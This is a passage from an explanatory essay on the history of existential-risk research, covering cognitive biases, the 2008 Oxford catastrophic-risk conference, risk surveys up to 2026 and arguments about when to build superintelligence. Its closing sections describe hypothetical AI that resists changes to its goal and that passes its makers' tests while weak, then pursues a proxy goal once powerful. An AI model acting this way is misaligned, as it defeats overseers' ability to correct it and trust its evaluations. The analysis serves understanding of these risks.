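| Scope neglect: ignoring the size of a problem | Asked what people would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds | $80, $78 and $88 |
| Overconfidence | Asked for ranges that people were 98% sure contained the right answer | The answer fell outside the range 43% of the time |
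| Bystander apathy | Let smoke into a room where people were waiting | 75% of people reported it when alone, but groups of three reported it only 38% of the time |

Yudkowsky thought that people probably underestimate the risk of extinction because nobody can remember one. He also pointed out that people are poor at combining probabilities. If a plan has seven independent steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of going right, the chance that all of them do is only 48 per cent, but people usually guess higher. If seven independent disasters each have a 10 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 52 per cent, but people usually guess lower. Extinction could happen in many different ways, so he expected people to underestimate the total risk.

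Scope neglect may help explain why Parfit's comparison of the two wars surprises people. Someone who would pay about the same to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000 is unlikely to feel much difference between the death of nearly everyone and the death of everyone. Yudkowsky also observed, without experimental evidence, that people who would never hurt a child sometimes say that perhaps humanity does not deserve to survive.

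These biases can distort estimates in either direction. Availability may make people too relaxed about a disaster that has never happened, while the conjunction fallacy may make them too worried about one that comes with a vivid story. A list of biases therefore can't show whether a particular estimate is too high or too low. Yudkowsky warned readers against using the list to attack opponents, because people who spot biases only in their opponents become harder to persuade. He told them to look for factual errors first.

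Most of the experiments have held up well since 2008, though many famous results in psychology have not. A 2014 project that repeated 13 effects with 36 groups of participants found anchoring even stronger than in the original study. Hindsight bias has also been replicated. The conjunction fallacy is real but depends on the wording, and people make the mistake less often when asked how many people out of 100 fit each description. Later surveys about scope have often found that people will pay more for a larger benefit, though seldom in proportion to its size.

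Bystander apathy has held up worst in later research. Yudkowsky had used it to explain why so few people worked on existential risk. In his account, each person sees nobody else alarmed and stays calm. In 2020 researchers published a study of security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. Somebody stepped in about nine times out of ten, and help was more likely when the crowd was larger. Yudkowsky could still be right, because a slow and uncertain danger is more like smoke in a waiting room than a fight in the street, but his explanation needs separate evidence.

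### Four days at the business school

The conference ran at Oxford's Saïd Business School from 17 to 20 July 2008 and opened with an evening lecture and then a party for the book. Over the next three days, an insurance specialist, a CERN physicist, several astronomers, a virologist and a climate scientist spoke on the same programme as Yudkowsky, Phoenix and Treder. Cirincione, Potter and Ackerman covered nuclear weapons on Saturday afternoon, and AI and nanotechnology followed on Sunday morning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg presented "Probing the Improbable", their work on flawed safety arguments. James Hughes and Steve Rayner discussed why people find prophecies of doom believable. The organizers also informally surveyed participants for their estimates.

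The speakers had different kinds of catastrophe in mind. Sir Crispin Tickell, a former British ambassador to the United Nations with a long interest in the environment, gave the opening lecture. Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?* reported that he named six main problems: overpopulation, damaged land, shortages of fresh water, climate change, fossil fuels and the loss of species. He later added dangerous new technologies as a seventh. Bostrom told the same small audience that the biggest risks included nuclear war, engineered plagues and a nanotechnology arms race, and that the worst dangers were probably decades away.

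Peter Taylor explained how insurers use computer models to estimate the chance of rare disasters, such as a severe earthquake. But both the models and the numbers put into them may be wrong. Taylor thought analysts were tempted to ignore both problems because they could not measure them, and that this led them to underestimate extreme events most of all. He also thought private insurance could cover very little of the losses from a global catastrophe.

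His chapter cited a 2007 World Economic Forum survey in which experts estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance, over ten years, of a collapse in asset prices costing more than $1 trillion. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed eight weeks after the conference, and losses in the crisis that followed far exceeded $1 trillion.

Anders Sandberg, a philosopher and neuroscientist who took part in the conference, summarized it a few days later in *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008). He said that practically every disagreement was about probability. Sometimes people were answering different questions, one about the next 50 years and another about the rest of time. For example, a giant asteroid is very unlikely to hit in any one year but almost certain to hit eventually if nobody stops it.

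### Hanson on power laws and refuges

Robin Hanson, the economist who had proposed the Great Filter, wanted to know which kinds of disaster do most of their harm in rare, enormous events. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), Hanson used a formula called a power law, which fits the records of many kinds of disaster:

P(*S* > *s*) = *k* × *s*^(−*α*)

The left-hand side is the chance that a disaster worse than *s* happens in a given period. The constant *k* sets how common such disasters are, and *α*, the power, sets how quickly they become rarer as they get worse. If *α* is 1, disasters that kill ten times as many people are ten times as rare, so large and small ones cause equal numbers of deaths in the long run. If *α* is below 1, the large ones cause more. Hanson's figures for deaths have these consequences:

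| Disaster | Power (*α*) | How much rarer disasters ten times as deadly are | Total deaths they cause, compared with the smaller ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes, terrorist attacks | 1.4 | 25 times | 0.4 times as many |
| Hurricanes | 0.58 | 3.8 times | 2.6 times as many |
| Wars, earthquakes | 0.41 | 2.6 times | 3.9 times as many |
| Plagues | 0.26 | 1.8 times | 5.5 times as many |

Hanson concluded that most of the expected deaths from wars and plagues come from events that would kill a large share of humanity. This holds only if the power-law pattern continues far beyond anything on record. His figure for plagues came from outbreaks of measles and whooping cough, and he acknowledged that other researchers disputed how far power laws extend. He applied the same reasoning to earthquakes, where it is hard to believe. Sandberg noted that earthquakes probably have an upper limit because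 each affects only one region, whereas a war could in principle reach everyone.

Hanson also thought many of the deaths would come from social collapse after the disaster. He compared the disaster to a slip on the stairs, where the main danger is falling all the way down. For example, a judge who fears for his life may take a bribe. Thieves then expect to escape punishment, and other people stop investing in anything that could be stolen.

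He assumed that humanity could recover if 100 people survived close together, since groups of about 70 seem to have founded the populations of Polynesia and the Americas. Their descendants might need up to 20,000 years to return to the present level of population and wealth.

To estimate the chance of extinction, Hanson extended the figures for war in two ways. If people hardly differ in their ability to survive, a disaster severe enough to kill most of them needs to be only a little worse to kill them all. The chance of extinction is then about 1 in 1,000 a year, or nearly 10 per cent a century. If people differ a great deal, because some live in remote places or have stores of food, he suggested:

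1/*D* = 1/*S* + 1/*T*

Here *D* is the number of deaths, *S* is the severity of the disaster and *T* is the total population. A disaster whose severity equals the population kills half of it, and one nine times as severe kills 90 per cent. In this version, the chance that fewer than 100 people survive is about 1 in 500,000 a year. The two results differ by a factor of 500, and we have no records of near-extinction to show which is closer to the truth.

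The calculation suggested a policy, however. If differences between people help the species to survive, governments could increase those differences by keeping a small group in a well-stocked refuge, perhaps in a deep mine. Hanson also proposed letting people buy and sell places in the refuge. Unlike a bet on extinction, a place would be valuable if disaster struck, so its price would show how likely buyers thought a disaster was. Sandberg liked the idea but thought even a small refuge would be expensive and have no visible use most of the time. He wondered whether it might be better to make sure that nomadic peoples in remote places could still support themselves.

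Refuges would help only in a fairly narrow range of disasters. In many, plenty of people would survive without them, and in some, such as the destruction of the whole planet, nobody inside would survive either. In *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) concluded that a refuge could keep enough people alive to rebuild civilization if it met certain conditions, including isolation.

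### The tragedy of the uncommons

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, gave a political explanation for the neglect of such dangers. In the "tragedy of the commons", people who share a resource such as a fishery each take too much, and together they ruin it. But they can see the catch shrinking, and over time many communities learn to set limits. Wiener used the phrase "tragedy of the uncommons" for rare, extreme events that give no such visible warning, so the public never presses for action. As societies solve their ordinary problems, these rare events make up more of the remaining danger.

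Bostrom had already argued that people cannot learn to prevent existential disasters by trial and error. Wiener extended this to disasters that people would survive but that happen too rarely for anyone to remember. He later suggested a testable claim in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), that the public worries more than experts do about dangers it has experienced and less about rare catastrophes. He also warned that a precaution against one catastrophe may make another more likely.

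### The policy workshop

On 21 July, the day after the conference, Tickell chaired a meeting of academics and policymakers on what governments could do, the British government in particular. Tickell (2008), in *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks*, listed six main recommendations:

- Fund more research on the most severe catastrophes that could happen in the next 10 to 50 years.
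- Do more internationally to stop the spread of nuclear material, especially highly enriched uranium.
- Plan for several catastrophes at once, and for a breakdown of public order.
- Use the climate, water and food bills then in preparation to encourage investment in protection against disasters.
- Use better forecasting methods, such as prediction markets, and check measures by cost-benefit analysis.
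- Start an international process for assessing new biotechnologies that could help people make weapons.

The advice on uranium was the most concrete. Potter said there were about 1,700 tonnes of highly enriched uranium in the world, and that civilian users could nearly always replace it with a less enriched form that can't be used in a simple bomb. He called Britain "unacceptably silent" on the issue, and complained that most countries punished drunk driving more severely than the export of weapons-grade nuclear material. Bostrom recommended larger stocks of food, and warned that a government's overreaction to a terrorist attack could kill at least ten times as many people as the attack.

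None of the six recommendations mentioned artificial intelligence, nanotechnology or human extinction. Potter thought it implausible that terrorists could threaten humanity's survival by nuclear means in the near future. His subject belonged at the meeting only because the organizers had chosen the wider definition.

That definition was a sensible choice for a field with so few members. It let Potter contribute without taking a view on posthumanity or the value of people who may never be born, which Bostrom's 2002 definition would have made difficult. But the wider definition groups a disaster that kills ten million people with one that kills everyone, nearly seven billion people in 2008. Bostrom and Ćirković wrote that how much worse extinction would be depends on disputed questions about the value of future lives, and they left those questions open. A government that cared only about the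 present population could reasonably spend most of its money on pandemics and unsecured uranium. One that accepted Parfit's argument would also have to fund refuges and other measures that matter only if almost everyone else is dead.

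## Where did artificial intelligence rank among the hazards?

The 2008 policy workshop left artificial intelligence out of its recommendations. Yet people at the conference that week had rated it as likely as any other hazard on the organizers' list to cause human extinction by 2100. Writers in the previous twelve years had usually ranked it lower or had not ranked it at all.

### The catalogues, 1996 to 2008

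| Work | Where thinking machines appear | What the writer put ahead of them |
|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | Fourth of nine man-made dangers | No ranking |
| Joy, 2000 | One of three technologies | No ranking |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Fourth of eleven bangs, second of four shrieks | Among the bangs: misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, the end of a simulation. Among the shrieks: a copied human mind |
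| Rees, 2003 | One of several new technologies | Engineered germs |
| Posner, 2004 | Named and set aside | Asteroids, colliders, abrupt warming, bioterrorism |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008 | One chapter of 22 | No ranking |

The list in Times Higher Education included Leslie's heading "disasters connected with computers", which covered both breakdowns in ordinary computers and machines that might take over. Leslie (1999), in *Risking human extinction*, described the second danger more plainly as "computers replacing humans entirely". Joy, who had long thought of conscious robots as science fiction, wrote in *Wired* that he was taken aback when he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil argue that they might arrive soon.

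Bostrom's fourth bang was a superintelligence whose makers give it the wrong goal by mistake. If they told it to solve a mathematical problem, it might turn the solar system into a computer, killing the person who asked in the process.

Machines played a larger part in Bostrom's paper than their fourth place suggests. All three of the shrieks he described involve minds on computers, including the intolerant world government, which a small group might set up using the first superintelligence. His main whimper also starts from minds that can copy themselves. He never merged his four lists into one, so nobody can tell how much of his 25 per cent risk estimate came from machines.

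Rees cared more about how soon a danger might arrive. According to The Independent's *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, he named super-intelligent robots alongside genetically modified organisms and self-copying nanomachines, but engineered germs alarmed him most because they were closer to reality. He kept this order in his foreword to the 2008 volume, where he expected people to face the danger from small groups with biological skills within ten to twenty years. AI came later in the foreword, after mind-altering drugs and brain implants, among developments he thought hard to predict. He wrote that a superintelligent machine might be the last invention humans need to make, and asked readers to keep their minds "open, or at least ajar" to ideas on the fringe of science fiction.

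Posner set robots aside as decades away, though Parson noted that he described the film *The Matrix* in detail and with affection. In *Catastrophe*, a review on the blog Bayesian Investor, Peter (2005) regretted how little the book offered on AI and guessed that Posner saw it as an engineering problem that better laws would not solve. Posner's choice made sense for a yearly budget, since an asteroid could strike next year and nobody yet knew how to build the robots in question, but it made less sense for research that might itself take decades.

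The 2008 volume had 22 chapters by 25 authors, according to a review by Baum (2009). Only one chapter, by Yudkowsky, was about AI. Nanotechnology also had one, nuclear weapons had two and natural hazards had three.

### The poll at the Oxford conference

During the conference, the organizers passed round an informal survey that asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. For each of eight hazards, people estimated the chance of at least a million deaths, at least a billion deaths, and human extinction. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the median answers, meaning that half the answers were higher and half lower. The last column divides the extinction figure by the figure for a million deaths:

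| Hazard | A million dead | A billion dead | Extinction | Extinction ÷ a million dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 7% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 3% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 10% |
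| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.08% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% | |

AI and nanotechnology weapons tied for the highest median estimate of extinction risk, at 5 per cent, but respondents thought nanotechnology weapons were much more likely than AI to kill a million people. For AI, the median estimate was 10 per cent for a million deaths and 5 per cent for both a billion deaths and extinction. This could mean that respondents expected any AI disaster that killed a billion people to kill everyone.

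Respondents thought natural pandemics were six times as likely as AI to kill a million people, but only a hundredth as likely to kill everyone. One probable reason is that a virus runs short of people to infect, whereas an AI smarter than humans could keep looking for survivors.

The last column can mislead, because the median for each question may come from a different person. Suppose three people put the chance that AI kills a million at 8, 10 and 50 per cent, and the chance of extinction at 8, 1 and 5 per cent. The medians are 10 and 5 per cent, so extinction appears to make up half of the risk, but two of the three people think it makes up only a tenth. The gap between AI and natural pandemics is far too wide to be explained this way.

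Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". The respondents had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophes, and some worked on the hazards they were rating. The published report did not give the number of respondents. It also left out blank answers, so if some people left a blank to mean zero, the true medians were lower.

The categories also overlapped, because wars could include nuclear wars and wars fought with nanotechnology weapons. The questions on wars and AI covered all deaths before 2100, while those on pandemics covered only the single worst outbreak, which helps to explain why wars scored 98 per cent.

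The total is roughly consistent with its parts. If the hazards were independent and nuclear wars were counted only as part of all wars, the medians would combine to about 16 per cent. That leaves about three percentage points for everything else, including asteroids and climate change, which were not on the list. Respondents could add their own hazards, and several added a totalitarian world government, climate disasters or resource shortages.

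They disagreed more about what to do. Several wanted nuclear disarmament, or at least arsenals too small to threaten the species, and many wanted defences against the misuse of biotechnology. Some thought governments should avoid funding research on AI and nanotechnology, while others wanted crash programmes so that responsible people would have the technology first and understand its risks.

### Why nanotechnology came first

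In 2002, Bostrom ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first because self-copying machines seemed easier to build than to defend against and would be hard for inspectors to find. Unlike a misprogrammed superintelligence, which would result from a mistake, this disaster required only one person who wanted to cause it.

People who wrote about nanotechnology also tended to think nobody could stop it. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* described it as inevitable unless civilization collapsed. Besides weapons and runaway replicators, *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk* (Phoenix and Treder, 2008) covered both radical changes to human bodies and engineering on a scale that could damage the whole planet.

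The field's social origins probably influenced the ranking too. Bostrom first presented his paper to the Foresight Institute, whose members already took Drexler's machines seriously, and Phoenix and Treder spoke at the Oxford conference. Specialists in ordinary chemistry or materials science would probably have ranked the hazards differently.

### Why the fear of nanotechnology faded

Some chemists had never believed that the molecular assemblers Drexler proposed could work. From 2001 Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that an assembler's fingers would be too fat to place single atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that living cells already build things with molecular machines and that his designs needed no such fingers. No experiment settled the argument, and nobody built an assembler.

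Most of what people called nanotechnology turned out to be new materials, coatings and components, which Phoenix and Treder themselves did not regard as a new class of danger. The shared name caused confusion. Posner wrote that people had already built primitive assemblers and cited his first chapter, but Peter found nothing there to support the claim.

Some of the danger from nanotechnology also came to be counted under AI. Bostrom had suggested in 2002 that a mind that made itself superhumanly intelligent could quickly perfect designs for nanotechnology. Anyone who expects superintelligence to come first can therefore treat destructive nanomachines as one of the weapons it might invent, and has little reason to list them separately.

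The change was gradual. In *Getting serious about existential risks*, Rees still named nanotechnology along with cyber and biological threats. *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an introduction to the field, has two chapters out of ten on AI and none on nanotechnology. People stopped worrying about Drexler's machines mainly because progress towards them was so slow. That is a reasonable basis for setting priorities, but it doesn't show that the machines are impossible or rule them out by 2100.

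### AI moves to the top

AI, by contrast, kept advancing. In 2012 a neural network easily beat older methods of recognizing images, and in 2016 a program defeated one of the world's best Go players. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and it became a bestseller. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) summarized its argument as a warning that true AI might be more dangerous than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons. So Bostrom, who had ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the bangs, now put AI first. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, Rees (2015) wrote that concern about advanced AI was rising on the agenda, "and rightly", and that people disagreed mostly about how soon it would come.

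Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) gave numbers for a similar ranking. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years, which makes a rough comparison with the Oxford poll possible:

| Hazard | Oxford poll, 2008 (extinction by 2100) | Ord, 2020 (existential catastrophe within 100 years) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 2% | About 3% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 5% | No separate estimate |
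| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 19% | About 17% |

The totals are almost equal, but AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's figures and about a quarter in the Oxford medians. Ord's figures are one philosopher's judgement, and they include permanent tyrannies and collapses that people would survive, so they would be lower if they counted only extinction.

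This difference in wording affects most comparisons with 2008. The Oxford figure was much lower than those in *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a 2021 survey of people who study AI risk. The Oxford question had left out later disasters, disasters with survivors, and harm from less capable AI, but a commenter on the 2021 survey doubted that these omissions could explain the gap, given what AI risk researchers mostly worried about around 2008.

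Surveys of AI researchers in general give lower figures. In 2023, 2,778 of them answered a survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, everyone who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes similar to extinction. There were four versions of the wording, and the median answer was 10 per cent for one and 5 per cent for the other three.

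About 20,000 researchers were invited, so roughly six in seven did not take part. One who declined was Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that such questions promote the idea that AI threatens human existence. People who shared his objection may have been less likely to answer, which would push the median up. In another survey, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that existential risk was the main worry of only 3 per cent of researchers. The two results are compatible, since a researcher can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about something that is already happening.

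Neither survey asked about other hazards, so neither can show where AI ranks. A forecasting tournament in 2022 did ask. From June to October, specialists in several hazards and superforecasters estimated risks from nuclear weapons, germs and AI. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median totals in the first and third rows of this table. For AI alone, the specialists are about 30 AI experts:

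| Outcome by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| The same, from AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction, from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction, from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Both groups gave AI a large share of the extinction risk, though their estimates of the risk from AI differed about eightfold. Superforecasters, however, thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity.

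The tournament's forecasts also differ from the Oxford poll on how an AI disaster would end. In the poll, the medians for a billion deaths and for extinction were equal. The tournament's threshold for a catastrophe was the death of a tenth of humanity, now about 800 million people, which is close to the poll's billion. But its extinction figures for AI were only about a quarter of the catastrophe figures among AI experts, and less than a fifth among superforecasters. The tournament counted a population below 5,000 as extinction, which makes the difference slightly more striking.

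Earlier estimates may have influenced both groups. One critic pointed out that the background reading on AI listed seven of them, four of which were exactly 5 per cent. The critic suspected the specialists of anchoring, one of the biases Yudkowsky had described in 2008. The superforecasters presumably had the same reading, but ended up with much lower estimates.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

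The closest successor to the Oxford poll dates from February 2026, when 59 leaders and thinkers in the field answered questions before a summit on existential security. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25 per cent, and their mean was 34 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable with the Oxford poll's 19 per cent, which covered only extinction. One respondent in 2026 put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent. As in the Oxford poll, the respondents already thought the subject deserved their time, and one critic complained that the summit's guests had been chosen partly for their shared outlook.

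The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now surveys a more varied group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. In the ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely it was that more than 10 per cent of humanity would die within five years from any cause, and then how likely it was that AI would directly cause that many deaths.

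The panel answered for different speeds of progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it equals or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports these medians for the experts:

| Progress by 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | AI's share of all catastrophic risk by 2100 |
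|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | About 30% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | 67% |

The institute calculated the shares in the last column by dividing each person's AI estimate by the same person's total and then taking the median. This avoids the problem with dividing the Oxford medians. By this measure, the experts rated AI above all other causes combined if progress is rapid, but not if it is slow. These figures are still for a catastrophe, and most of its survivors would have died in the AI disaster imagined at Oxford.

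*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" (2025)* objected that even the slowest scenario assumed very fast progress. If so, the panel could not say what it expected from a real slowdown, and the 30 per cent share might be too high for such a world. The objection does not affect the comparison between the two scenarios.

The old disagreement between experts and superforecasters disappears for smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 per cent probability that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with medians of 70 per cent among superforecasters and 35 per cent among the public. The low probabilities of extinction that superforecasters gave in 2022 therefore do not necessarily mean that they expect AI to be safe.

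Other recent work compares the dangers of AI only with one another. Noetel (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 of these dangers over three rounds, a procedure known as a Delphi study. The results can guide work on AI, but they cannot show whether a government should spend additional money on AI risks or on pandemics.

Even the 2026 panel found that comparison difficult. Members who gave AI a large share of the risk argued that it was becoming so entangled with every other danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial on their own. If terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed a billion people, forecasters would disagree about whether AI directly caused the deaths. The Oxford poll would have counted them under engineered pandemics.

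## How could advanced AI be both a threat and a remedy?

Several of the people who most feared advanced AI also wanted somebody to build it, which set it apart from risks such as asteroid strikes and nuclear war. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom warned that a badly programmed superintelligence might turn the solar system into a computer, but he also recommended developing superintelligence early because it would help to reduce other risks.

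In that warning, the machine's makers want a mathematical problem solved and mistakenly make this subgoal its final goal. People solve mathematical problems for the sake of something else, such as a safer bridge, and would stop if the work began to kill people. The machine has no hostile aim, but the solution is its only goal, so it has no reason to stop, and more computing power always improves its chances of success. Bostrom thought a war between people and robots of roughly human ability, as in films, was extremely unlikely.

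### The order of inventions

Bostrom thought people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence sooner or later, because people get around bans on profitable technologies. But he thought they could influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. In biology, governments would pay for vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delay work on new weapons for as long as possible.

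This policy is harder to apply to technologies that help attackers and defenders equally. Bostrom thought it was still worthwhile for responsible countries to develop them, because doing so would increase their lead over possible enemies. But nearly every government considers itself responsible, so this advice could encourage the arms races he wanted to prevent.

Bostrom listed a few technologies that would help against many dangers at once, including surveillance, ways of making people more intelligent, and superintelligence. A superintelligence could advise governments and speed up work on nanotechnology, which would shorten the dangerous period between the first self-copying machines and the defences against them. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, so he wanted superintelligence to come first. But nanotechnology would make it much easier to copy human minds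 onto computers, so he allowed that people who thought a copied mind was a safer route to superintelligence than a programmed one might prefer the opposite order.

Suppose nanotechnology has a 20 per cent chance of ending humanity if people face it alone, and a 2 per cent chance if a friendly superintelligence helps them. Suppose also that superintelligence itself has a 30 per cent chance of ending humanity, whenever it arrives. If superintelligence comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.70 × 0.98, or about 69 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance is 0.80 × 0.70, or 56 per cent.

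However, developing superintelligence sooner may leave less time to make it safe. If hurrying raised its risk from 30 to 45 per cent, the chance of surviving both would drop to about 54 per cent and the advantage would disappear. Bostrom's argument for developing superintelligence first works only if its risk depends little on when it arrives.

### Giving a machine the right goal

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including science, general wisdom and social skills. This definition excluded the chess computer Deep Blue, which could only play chess, and the scientific community, which is too loosely connected to count as one mind.

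Nick Bostrom thought a superintelligence could have almost any goal. Its goal might be to serve humanity, or only to make as many paperclips as possible, in which case it would turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It would also resist any attempt to change its goal, because with a different goal it would make fewer paperclips.

Bostrom drew some hope from the same reasoning. Someone who cares about a friend does not want to become someone who would hurt that friend. A superintelligence that started out friendly would therefore have a reason to stay friendly, and he recommended building it with one explicit top goal so that this argument would apply. Today's developers mostly train neural networks on examples and feedback instead, and nobody can inspect a network to find its top goal. The argument therefore gives much less reassurance about these systems.

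Bostrom also suggested letting the machine work out what people really want. Its makers could ask it to estimate how they would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time, with better memories and more intelligence. They would then not have to define a good future as exactly. But this would help only if the machine already had the goal of answering honestly and acting on the answer.

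He concluded that the way to minimize the overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". "Astronomical Waste", his article of the same year, puts safety far ahead of speed. The two positions are consistent if building superintelligence early is itself safer, because it would then protect people from other hazards sooner. But care takes time, so his advice leaves open how long to wait.

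### How long to wait

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* offers a way to answer this. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do practically any mental task a person can, though the model is about superintelligence. Suppose other hazards, such as engineered viruses, have a constant chance *p* of ending humanity each year. Building a superintelligence today would carry a one-time risk *R*, and preparation lowers that risk at a yearly rate *k*. If the machine works as intended, it removes the other hazards for good. The chance of surviving a delay of *T* years and then the arrival of superintelligence is:

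*S* = *e*^(−*pT*) × (1 − *R* × *e*^(−*kT*))

Another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as it lowers the one-time risk by more than the other hazards add. The best moment comes when the one-time risk has fallen to *p* / (*p* + *k*). If *p* is 0.1 per cent and *k* is 10 per cent, that is about 1 per cent. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, the totals are:

| Delay | Risk from other hazards while waiting | Risk when superintelligence arrives | Total risk |
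|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 years | 1.0% | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| 30 years | 3.0% | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| 60 years | 5.8% | 0.05% | 5.9% |
| 100 years | 9.5% | Almost 0% | 9.5% |

The best delay here is 30 years, but it changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Other hazards (*p*) | Rate of preparation (*k*) | Starting risk (*R*) | Best delay | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 20% | 30 years | 3.9% |
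| 1% | 10% | 20% | 8 years | 16% |
| 5% | 10% | 20% | None | 20% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 80% | 44 years | 5.2% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 20% | 9 years | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 20% | 79 years | 16% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 20% | None | 20% |

The case for building advanced AI soon is stronger when the world faces more danger from other sources, and weaker when the AI itself is more dangerous. The best delay is longest when researchers prepare at an intermediate pace. If they make progress quickly, they need only a short delay, and if they make almost none, there is little point in waiting.

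This helps explain Bostrom's early preference for haste. He expected nanotechnology to bring a period of extreme danger, and if that meant a risk of 5 per cent a year, building superintelligence at once would be the best choice in this example. That danger has not arrived, which removes much of his original reason to hurry. Even on his own assumptions, people could have used the years before the first self-copying machine to prepare, because such machines would not add to *p* until one existed.

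The model also shows why a single government might move too soon. A government that fears a nuclear attack may put the yearly risk to its own country at 1 per cent, and would then accept a 9 per cent risk from superintelligence, when the best threshold for humanity is 1 per cent. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* infers that publishing a safety technique could increase the danger, if the technique makes the machine safe enough for such a government to launch but not safe enough for everyone else. This is true only if somebody more careful would otherwise have finished first. Without such a rival, a technique that cuts the risk from 15 to 5 per cent does no harm, because the government would launch at once at 5 per cent instead of about five years later at 9 per cent.

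### Yudkowsky on minds in general

Yudkowsky wrote more than Bostrom about why the one-time risk might be high. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, his chapter in the volume that Bostrom and Ćirković edited, began with people's habit of expecting other minds to resemble human ones.

People everywhere have similar minds, with the same basic emotions, because complicated biological machinery can evolve only from genes that nearly everyone already has. If an organ needed ten genes and half the population had each one, only 1 person in 1,024 would have all ten, so the organ would hardly ever work. An AI does not share this evolutionary history. Yudkowsky pictured all possible minds as a huge map on which humans occupy one tiny dot, and thought two AIs might have less in common than a person and a petunia.

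In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that nobody can predict what "AI" in general will do. He mocked attempts to do so with the "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake", which reasons that because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of them. The argument skips the question of whether the superintelligence would want to bake them. People make the same mistake when they argue that AI will wipe out humanity, or cure disease, because it could. AI is both a threat and a remedy because its abilities would serve either end, and its makers have to choose which.

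The makers of an AI might fail to give it the values they intended and not notice. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed training machines to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then to value it. Yudkowsky objected that a system trained on smiling faces might respond just as well to tiny pictures of smiles. While the system was weak, it could get what it valued only by pleasing people, so it would pass every test its makers could run before it became powerful. After that, it might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces instead, because that would be easier.

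In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework for training machines through rewards, with one kind of neural network. Hibbard was right about the distinction, but Yudkowsky's objection does not depend on it. In Hibbard's design, people's agreement would teach the machine to recognize happiness, but a powerful machine might find ways to produce the signs of agreement without making anyone happy.

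### One chance to get it right

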